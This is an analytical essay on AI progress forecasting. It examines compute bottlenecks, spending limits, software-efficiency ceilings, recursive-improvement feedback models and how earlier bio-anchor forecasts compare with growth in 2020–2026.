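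The assumption that research slows to the pace of the economy is the weakest part of the argument, because research budgets don't have to follow compute budgets. A company that stopped expanding its data centres could spend some of the savings on researchers, and AI might do more of the research itself. Davidson's returns are also partly ratios of historical trends, so they have the problems of such estimates. His illustration is best read as showing what happens if research does slow that much.

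### Compute for experiments

Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, so software research needs compute as well as people. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, slower growth in compute would slow software progress no matter how many researchers a developer hired.

Developers spend heavily on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experimental work and 10% for the final training runs of its products. They report similar proportions at Chinese developers and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. These budgets show that experiments are valuable at current prices, but not how much progress would slow if compute became scarce. Researchers could choose experiments more carefully, or run smaller ones and extrapolate.

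The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and extra researchers can largely make up for scarce compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. When σ is zero, the company has to use them in fixed proportions.

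Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ from these changes was 2.58, which would make compute a mild bottleneck at most.

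In another version of the estimate, progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips were getting cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The second result rests on very little data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that assuming a constant ratio could make their estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final runs, although the two figures may define training differently. The paper can't settle the dispute, but it clearly shows which question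 the dispute depends on.

In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson says a closely related crux is whether the improvements that matter most in large models also show up in small ones. The evidence is mixed. Even tiny experiments show that the transformer beats the older LSTM, but researchers needed many expensive runs to find the Chinchilla rule.

Slower growth in training runs would also ease the shortage. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the number of experiments depends on research compute divided by the compute of the largest runs. If those runs stopped growing while chips improved 49% a year, a fixed research budget would pay for 49% more frontier-sized experiments each year. Researchers would miss methods that work only at larger scales, but they could search much more thoroughly at the scale they had.

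### Forecasts of a slowdown around 2030

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) projects the cost of the computers used to train frontier models. GPT-4 used about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2022, and Nesov expected a system of 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. The 2026 system would have about 160 times as much computing power, an increase of 3.55× a year. The cost of such systems grows 2.35× a year. At that rate, a $25 billion system in 2026 would be followed by one costing $140 billion in 2028 and another costing $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible, but doubts that anyone could pay for the 2030 system unless AI had become far more capable by then.

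Once budgets stop growing, computing power can grow only as fast as price-performance, which he estimates improves 1.4× a year. Training compute would rise 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold rise would take until about 2050. In the comments on the post, he allowed for slow growth in budgets and moved that date to 2045.

So far, compute has grown about as fast as this forecast predicted. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year. Starting from 100,000 H100s in September 2024, that pace gives the equivalent of 1.1 million two years later, almost exactly what Nesov expected for 2026. Price-performance has improved a little faster than he assumed. At 49% a year, the second 2,000-fold rise would end in about 2047 even with flat budgets.

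His assumption about money looks less secure. He suggested that if AI did not get much better, the most successful companies might level off at around $100 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue had already reached $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was still growing very quickly. But a $770 billion system would cost more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026. Higher revenue could therefore delay the slowdown by a year or two without making the 2030 system affordable.

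Progress might also slow later than compute growth does. One commenter on the post expects that if compute growth drops sharply by 2029, progress won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems. The commenter also guesses that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped at once, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. This is longer than the 11 months calculated above, partly because companies could find better uses for the staff and chips they already had.

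*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It uses OpenAI's projections of compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028, and assumes that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens during the slowdown.

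The paper tested part of this model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each with models of several sizes trained in much the same way. Time horizon rose with training compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude, with slight signs of flattening at the top. If that flattening is real, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

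Adding researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress changes the forecast little. If researchers get about two thirds of the weight, halving compute growth still cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45%, because smaller training runs reduce capability directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, predicts a milder slowdown, partly offset by more investment in algorithms. We can't yet tell from the 2026 evidence which forecast is right, because OpenAI's compute growth has not slowed. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

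Edelman and Ho at Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that growing delays between investment and results would slow the build-out of compute. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes two or three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. They estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the delay. If investors wait to see the returns on one project before funding the next, these delays accumulate and push a trillion-dollar cluster back from about 2030 to 2035.

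So far investors have not waited, contrary to the forecast's assumption that they would be cautious. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2× a year when Edelman and Ho wrote, and its growth has since sped up to 3× a year. Lenders also agreed to finance much of Anthropic's build-out before seeing the revenue it would bring. Construction still takes time, though, and this may matter more once AI needs many new chip factories.

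Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic, and expects compute, investment, data, hardware and energy to keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might be slower. Sevilla and Edelman expected a training run of 10^29 FLOP by 2030, only twice the size that Nesov thinks a $140 billion system could support. The forecasters therefore disagree less about this decade than their conclusions suggest, and mainly about how much AI will earn by the end of it.

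### Could capability keep rising anyway?

Developers could make AI more capable by using more compute to run models instead of to train them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6×. Models can therefore work on problems for longer, or in larger numbers, than the growth in chips alone would allow. But part of this gain comes from new chips, so it would also shrink if spending stopped growing.

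Nesov also doubted how far training models to reason could go. In one study he cites, models trained on problems with checkable answers beat the original models on the first few attempts, but the original models overtook them once both had somewhere between eight and 400 attempts, depending on the test. The training may therefore have made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. A commenter replied that this could be enough, because developers could train a new model on the trained model's correct answers, then repeat the process from a higher starting point.

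Recent results in mathematics give that reply some support, since computers can check proofs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's models settled the exponent of matrix multiplication and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and computers checked at least part of each proof. Those results don't show which training method was responsible, and many useful tasks have no automatic check.

Data looks more likely to add to a slowdown than to prevent one. Mixture-of-experts models save compute but need more text. Nesov estimates that a very sparse one trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would ideally learn from 1,400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, an unfiltered web archive, held about 240 trillion before 2023. Repeating text up to about five times works nearly as well as new text, and repeating it up to 15 times still helps somewhat. Beyond that, developers would need other material, such as video or model-generated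 text.

A learning method that needed far less data would remove this problem. Such methods probably exist, since people learn from much less text than language models do, but nobody can predict when researchers will find one. A better method could also compensate for the end of spending growth and even postpone it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that more capable AI already brings companies more revenue, which pays for more compute.

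## Whether automated research can outrun diminishing returns before the limits

Revenue from AI speeds up progress indirectly by paying for more compute, but AI that does research could speed it up directly. Each gain in software efficiency takes more research than the last, and companies have so far supplied that extra research by hiring more people and buying more chips. If AI systems did all the research, better software would itself lead to more research, because the same chips could run more or better AI researchers. Progress could then speed up without new hardware, at least until software efficiency neared its limit.

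### When feedback beats diminishing returns

In the research law, software efficiency S grows at a rate proportional to S^(−φ) × I^λ, where I is research input. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. A doubling of S then doubles the research those chips can do, so I is proportional to S, and

growth rate of S = constant × S^a, where a = λ − φ

Growth speeds up if a is positive, which means that r, the ratio λ/φ, is above 1. If r is exactly 1, each doubling of efficiency speeds up research just enough to offset diminishing returns, so the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, growth slows even though AI does all the research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from the evidence on r that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

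λ determines how quickly growth speeds up, since a can also be written as λ × (1 − 1/r). With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.5, a is 0.083, and a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the growth rate by only 21%. Efficiency still becomes infinite in a finite time under this equation. If software improved 3× a year before automation and automation made progress eight times as fast, efficiency would become infinite after about 16 months. This is impossible in practice, so the model must include a ceiling on efficiency.

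### The same feedback under a ceiling

Let s be the natural logarithm of the gain so far and L the distance to the ceiling at the start, also in natural logarithms. With the damping factor from *GATE*, the growth rate becomes

g = g0 × exp(a·s) × (1 − s/L)

Feedback raises the growth rate by a fraction a for each unit of s, and the ceiling lowers it by a fraction 1/(L − s). The two effects balance when the remaining distance, L − s, equals 1/a. Growth therefore peaks at

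s = L − 1/a

With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.5, 1/a is 12 units, or 5.2 orders of magnitude. Growth speeds up while the ceiling is further away than that and slows down once it is closer.

If software starts 12 orders of magnitude below its ceiling, growth peaks at only 1.6 times its starting rate, after a gain of about 6.8 orders of magnitude, and falls back to the starting rate after about 10.4. If the ceiling is only four orders of magnitude away, growth slows from the start, even though r is above 1. Halfway to that ceiling, growth is at 73% of its starting rate.

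The table varies r and λ, and compares gradual damping with a hard stop, in which the feedback works at full strength until efficiency reaches the ceiling. Each cell gives the highest growth rate as a multiple of the starting rate. For gradual damping, brackets show how many orders of magnitude software efficiency rises before growth peaks.

| r | λ | Ceiling 12 away, damped | Ceiling 12 away, hard stop | Ceiling 4 away, damped | Ceiling 4 away, hard stop |
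|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.1× (3.3) | 4× | declines from outset | 1.6× |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.6× (6.8) | 10× | declines from outset | 2.2× |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 8× (9.4) | 100× | 1.1× (1.4) | 4.6× |
| 2 | 0.5 | 53× (10.3) | 1,000× | 1.6× (2.3) | 10× |

The speed-up depends heavily on r. If the ceiling is distant, raising r from 1.2 to 2, a change well within the uncertainty of the published estimates, turns a mild speed-up into a 53-fold one. If the ceiling is near, even an r of 2 produces little acceleration under gradual damping.

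The pace of software progress also depends heavily on how the limit takes effect. In the example with an eightfold initial speed-up, software would gain all 12 orders of magnitude in about 15 months if the limit had no effect until software reached it, but only about six in the same time if the limit slowed progress gradually.

### A simulation of the whole process

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after an AI developer fully automated its research. They define full automation as the point at which AI could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume the developer's compute stays constant from then on.

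The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. The first doubling takes three months, their estimate of the recent pace, divided by the initial speed-up from automation. After each doubling, the time for the next one changes by a factor of

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p measures how strongly progress responds to extra research labour when compute is fixed, so it does the work of λ in the formula above. The simulation also lowers r step by step, to zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden ran this many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

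| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Estimates of the initial speed-up come mostly from asking researchers. Five of them estimated how much faster AI progress as a whole would become, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, this means software would improve about 10 times as fast. When asked about each source of speed-up separately, the same researchers gave higher figures, which implied a factor of 28. Answers to another survey, about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of the compute, implied a factor of 21. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median,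 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

They measure results in years of progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both compute and software. Since they credit software with half of those gains, three years of progress in one year means six years' worth of software improvement.

| Progress | Probability within one year | Probability within four months |
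|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Making ten years of progress in one year requires a software ceiling more than 10 orders of magnitude away and an r that stays favourable until software is close to that ceiling. Davidson and Houlden think both could be true but probably aren't. Making thirty years of progress in one year would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, or a new kind of AI whose progress isn't measured by effective compute.

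Running their equations with every input at its median gives roughly 25 doublings of software in the first year, which is about three years of progress. But r falls below 1 after seven or eight doublings, and by the end of the year software is improving at about a third of its starting rate. If the initial eightfold speed-up had lasted all year, software would have doubled 32 times. In the median case, the burst of progress therefore comes from the initial speed-up, and the feedback over the year is too weak to sustain it.

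Both rules for how the ceiling slows growth are guesses, but theirs is much more pessimistic than *GATE*'s damping factor once feedback is included. Under their rule, growth peaks when r falls to 1. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, the peak comes a sixth of the way there, or after two of 12 orders of magnitude. With λ (or p) at 0.5, growth halfway to the ceiling is 0.34 times its starting rate under their rule and 1.6 times under the damping factor.

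### Disputes over the inputs

In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, one critic objected that its equations, probability distributions and simulation were out of proportion to the evidence, because many of the numbers are guesses. The critic thought readers without time for all 40 pages would probably overestimate how much Davidson and Houlden knew. Another reader argued that the distance to the ceiling nearly determines the answer, so estimating that distance comes close to circular reasoning.

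Davidson accepted part of this criticism and removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting how big the explosion would be. But he defended the simulation, which is only a few lines of code. He argued that it helped him understand what his own guesses implied and let other people test theirs.

A reader pointed out an arithmetic error in the paper's upper estimate for improvements beyond the human brain, and Davidson reran the simulation with 16 orders of magnitude instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 15%. The ten-years-in-one forecast is therefore more sensitive to errors about a distant ceiling than the three-years-in-one forecast, which is fairly robust to them.

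This also partly answers the circularity objection, because the result for three years depends mainly on the initial speed-up and on r, for which there is some evidence, though it is thin.

Counting smarter researchers is a harder problem. The simulation treats an AI that is better at research as a larger number of ordinary copies. One commenter doubted that any number of average researchers could match a system far more intelligent than any person. Davidson replied that the model unrealistically converts better thinking into extra copies, but also unrealistically assumes that extra copies keep helping without limit, and he hopes the two assumptions roughly cancel. This is a reasonable way to get a number, but it means data on human research teams provide little evidence about r once AI is well beyond human ability.

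The evidence on r is also disputed. A report summarised in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assigns two thirds of the research input to compute and one third to labour. If compute is fixed, feedback can increase only labour, which cuts effective returns about threefold, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate much less to account for the shortage of experimental compute, from about 4 to 3. With their other adjustments unchanged, a threefold cut would leave r near 0.5, and automation would speed up progress once, with the effect then fading.

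### What happened in 2026

The best evidence that AI is already accelerating research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

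The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, and only Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

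METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), but considers that share very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version.

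If overall progress has doubled, software progress has probably more than doubled. If software supplied half of the earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and AI accounts for 80% of the doubling, then AI has made software progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is already above the low end of their range for the speed-up from full automation, though Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. The simulation's sudden jump in speed therefore looks unrealistic. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which the speed-up builds over five years. The chance of ten years of progress within one year rises from 17% to 32% in that version, mostly because it starts earlier, when r is higher and there is more room below the ceiling.

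METR's finding doesn't show that r is above 1. Any large increase in research input speeds up progress for a while, whatever the value of r, and much of the recent increase came from using AI more heavily. At OpenAI, the average researcher used agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day in October 2026, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). A company can raise the share of its compute that goes to automated researchers only until it has no more to reassign. After that, the input from AI can grow only as fast as chip supply and software improvements allow. Progress would have to keep accelerating after that point, without a faster supply of chips, to show that r is above 1.

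METR looked for signs of slowing and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. This is weak evidence against a very near ceiling, and it doesn't help determine whether the ceiling is four or 12 orders of magnitude away.

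### How much of the research AI can do

The feedback condition assumes that AI does all the research, and experiments in 2026 found that it could not yet do so. Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best result was 15% of the human method's gain.

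This is one method, and matching a successful paper is a demanding standard that most human projects would also fail. But Normal Tech's earlier study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, found similar weaknesses. Agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers, whose authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data and finished with more than half their budget unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers they were judging and may have preferred their own approach, which makes their verdicts less reliable but can't explain the unspent budgets.

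AI is much better at the routine parts of research than at the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of the rise may be due to changes in what researchers chose to delegate. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

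Research ideas still came mostly from people. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with the company's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

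OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Someone who would work with only 60% of the staff to keep the agents values them about as much as a two-thirds increase in staff. That is a large benefit, but far smaller than the 900-fold increase in research labour that Davidson and Houlden assume for full automation.

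The futurist Ramez Naam uses such data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* to estimate that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his threshold corresponds to an r of 1, this implies an r of 0.1 to 0.2, below the range that Davidson and Houlden considered. He also notes that OpenAI's models completed only 86% of tasks of under 15 minutes without help. But that figure comes from the first seven months of 2026, and success rates for longer tasks have risen quickly since. These success rates are better evidence of when full automation will arrive than of what r will be once it has.

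Naam's second argument concerns λ and would still apply after full automation. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he finds that extra agents working in parallel solve many problems faster, but their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. If so, λ is small. Since a equals λ × (1 − 1/r), a small λ would make any acceleration slow, and it would also lower r unless φ were equally small. However, better software can provide AIs that think better as well as more copies. One such AI might contribute what a thousand copies of its predecessor could not, and tests with today's models can't measure that.

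### Extending the room through chips

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops through which AI can speed up its own development. In the first, AI improves software. In the second, it designs better chips, which run more AI. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the power plants and other equipment those factories need.

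The chip loops matter even if r for software is below 1. Suppose the stock of compute grows at a rate c and software at a rate g, both as continuous rates. AI research input then grows at c + g. On the long-run path far from any ceiling, software grows r times as fast as its input, so g = r(c + g), and effective compute grows at

c + g = c/(1 − r)

With r at 0.5, automated research doubles the growth rate that chips alone would provide. If the stock of chips grew 2.5× a year, effective compute would grow 6.25× a year. When r is below 1, software progress can't accelerate by itself, but it can still amplify growth in hardware for as long as that growth lasts.

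**Chip design** has higher returns to research than software, by the estimates given earlier, but less room to improve. With an r of 5, a λ of 0.5 and a thousandfold gain left in FLOP per dollar, growth under gradual damping would peak at about twice its starting rate, after FLOP per dollar had risen roughly 80-fold. This assumes that research input rises in step with chip performance. With the r of 1.8 used in *GATE*, the peak would be only 11% above the starting rate. Reversible chips could raise the limit and let growth accelerate for longer.

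Even these figures assume that better chips take effect at once. In practice, a new design has to be manufactured and tested, and then helps only as data centres buy it. AI could shorten the design work and replace some physical tests with simulation, but it would still have to wait for factories to process the wafers.

**Chip production** has far more room to grow. Forethought estimates that AI's energy use could rise by about five orders of magnitude on Earth, and several more in space. Diminishing returns to research also matter less here, since a second factory can copy the first. The pace depends on how long the industrial base takes to reproduce itself. If robots, mines, power plants and chip factories together took two years to build an equal set, production would grow 41% a year. AI spending is currently growing faster than that, but it has been drawing labour and materials from the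 rest of the economy. Once AI had taken as much as it could from other industries, output could grow faster only if the machines built one another more quickly.

The loops would therefore probably start to speed up progress at different times. Software progress could accelerate within months of full automation and then slow as r fell, before new chips had made much difference. Better chip designs might begin to increase the amount of research a year or two later, and expanded production later still. If the software ceiling is near, progress could slow for several years after the initial acceleration, until the hardware gains arrive. If the ceiling is distant, software might still be improving quickly when the new chips arrive, and each new generation of chips would increase the research available for the next.

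## Forecasts that built in ceilings, and how they have fared

A ceiling delays a capability only if the capability needs more effective compute than developers can reach before growth fades. Suppose an AI system that could do most human jobs needed a thousand times the effective compute of today's largest training runs. A hard limit at a million times today's level would not delay it, though growth that slowed gradually toward that limit would delay it somewhat. If the system needed a billion times today's level, the same limit would rule it out. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how much compute a capability needs as well as where the ceilings are.

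Since 2020, several forecasters have built in limits on compute price, software efficiency and spending. Effective compute has grown much faster than the early forecasts assumed, so the dates they predicted now look too late. The limits remain untested because none of these factors has come near them.

### Cotra's caps

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. She capped FLOP per dollar at 10^24 and spending on one training run at 1% of the largest economy's output, or about $200 billion. She also capped the gains from better algorithms, at a level that varied with her estimates of the compute required.

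The caps on price and spending multiply to 2 × 10^35 physical FLOP. Cotra compared the compute that developers could afford with six estimates of how much transformative AI would need using 2020 algorithms. She called the estimates biological anchors because each starts from the brain, the genome or evolution. Three assume a neural network that does as much computation as a brain, but they differ in how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether a small change to it has helped. The table uses the medians and weights in Epoch AI's summary of her work.

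| Anchor | Basis | Weight | Median FLOP | Algorithmic gain needed at 2 × 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 | none |
| Short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 15% | 10^32 | none |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 | none |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | none |
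| Long horizon | Feedback within 32 years | 20% | 10^37 | 50× |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 | 500,000× |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six anchors were far too low. At the ceiling, physical compute alone would be enough for anchors with 60% of the weight. That figure is rough because each anchor is the centre of a wide distribution.

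Cotra's median date of 2050 hardly depended on the ceilings. She assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, after which spending and FLOP per dollar would each double every 2.5 years. On those assumptions, spending would reach its cap in about 2046, and the largest run in 2050 would use roughly 2 × 10^32 physical FLOP, about a thousandth of the ceiling. If better algorithms halved the compute requirement every two or three years, they would by then have multiplied effective compute by 300 to 6,000, bringing it to between 5 × 10^34 and 10^36 FLOP, near the middle of her anchors.

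The cap of 10^24 FLOP per dollar therefore affected only later dates, though ordinary chips probably can't reach it. Her forecast was about 4 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar in 2050. It would not have passed 10^22, the limit for 16-bit computation on CMOS chips even if the chips were free, until about 2061.

### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model used Cotra's distribution of requirements but let AI speed up research and allowed more spending. Its median date for AGI, which he defined as AI that can perform almost all cognitive tasks, was 2043, compared with 2053 under Cotra's approach.

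Davidson explains the spending cap in his full *Takeoff speeds report*. He took wages to be about 60% of world output and reasoned that AI doing the same work might earn a similar share. He cut this to 10% to allow for other running costs and for the possibility that AI would earn less than people do now. He then assumed that one training run could use at most a tenth of the world's compute, for example by taking 30% of it for four months. Together, these limits allow a run to cost 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion, compared with 0.25% under Cotra's cap.

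In most of Davidson's simulations, AGI arrives before training runs become that expensive. The limit on one run's share of the world's compute matters much sooner. In 2022, Davidson thought this share could still grow by three or four orders of magnitude, but expected only one or two to remain by 2030. According to *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025), the share reaches its limit in about 2029 with the model's original settings. After that, the physical compute of the largest run grows only about 25% a year.

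In the model, the returns to chip research fall gradually towards zero as chips approach their physical limits. Returns to software research also eventually worsen.

Davidson also capped spending on chip research, at 1% of world output in his summary and 3% in the full report. The higher figure seems to be left over from an earlier draft. He derived it from chip sales of $30 trillion a year, but elsewhere in the report he assumes about $10 trillion. Scaling the research budget down in proportion gives 1%.

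### Later models

*GATE* combines its damping factor with a heat limit of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year worldwide. A training run that used a tenth of that would still be 100 times larger than Cotra's physical ceiling. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts AGI in 2034 under its median settings.

That work describes a newer model, from December 2025, which estimates the requirement differently. Its developers extrapolate the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to replace a company's whole coding staff. They assume that growth in compute and staff may slow as chips, investment, energy or recruits run short. In the model, after AI has automated research, its abilities level off at what the developers call the limits of intelligence. These limits slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect on how long AI takes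 to become superintelligent.

Diminishing returns affected their dates more than this final limit did. The new model puts AI that codes better than the best human programmers in December 2031, about five years later than their previous model did. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of those years, and the need for experimental compute accounts for another. About two more come from a smaller estimated speed-up from AI before that date, partly because the developers had overlooked diminishing returns in the old model. That model implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever.

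*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* uses ceilings to estimate the latest plausible date instead of the most likely one. In its forecast, spending on the largest training run rises quickly and then levels off at either $1 billion or $100 billion. The forecast leaves out algorithmic progress on the assumption that by the time developers can afford as much compute as nature used, they will be about as good as nature at turning compute into intelligence.

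Whether the ceilings matter then depends on how much compute developers need. If they need only the compute of one human lifetime, 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, they already have it. If they have to repeat even a shortened version of human evolution, they need at least 10^31 FLOP. At 2020 prices, a $100 billion training run would provide 10^28 FLOP. Closing that 1,000-fold gap would take about 23 years if compute kept getting 1.35 times cheaper each year relative to the size of the economy. But if hardware progress had almost stopped by 2050, the largest run in 2100 would still have only about a sixth of the compute needed.

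The table compares the ceilings in these models, along with the software-only simulation by Davidson and Houlden.

| Forecast | Spending or total compute | FLOP per dollar | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 1% of the largest economy's output on one run | 10^24 | A maximum for each anchor |
| Davidson, 2023 | 10% of world output on compute, a tenth of it on one run | Returns to research fall towards zero near physical limits | Returns to research worsen over time |
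| *GATE*, 2025 | 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year worldwide | Damped growth towards a maximum | Damped growth towards a maximum |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Compute held constant | Held constant | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI automates research |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025 | Growth in compute slows | Included in compute | Levels off at the "limits of intelligence" |
| *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* | $1 billion or $100 billion on one run | Progress continues, or fades by 2030, 2050 or 2200 | No progress counted |

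### The check against 2020–2025

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on Crox's work, reports that effective compute grew about 10.7× a year, while Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts implied 3.6×. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 140,000-fold at the actual rate and about 600-fold at the forecast rate. At the forecast rate, 140,000-fold growth would take more than nine years.

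Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts assumed algorithms would improve 1.3× a year, but according to the comparison the actual rate was 3×. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices but left out the trend towards longer training runs.

The 3× figure is uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives about 3.5× by another method. Even at the 2.1× a year that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed from known innovations, effective compute would grow 7.6×, about twice the forecast.

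Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on the AlexNet image-recognition results, but assumed slower progress than they showed for transformative AI because researchers could not measure their progress on a system nobody had built. Progress at the frontier has been faster than she assumed.

The error that mattered in her forecast was about algorithms, which the blogger Nostalgebraist had mentioned almost in passing. Nostalgebraist's main objection was that the whole forecast rested on Moore's law continuing, which is a reasonable worry about the second half of the century.

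A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much more the growth rates in Cotra's model mattered than the caps. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put predictions from superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, into the model and left the caps unchanged. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly, doubling every 8.4 years, and the price of compute to fall more slowly.

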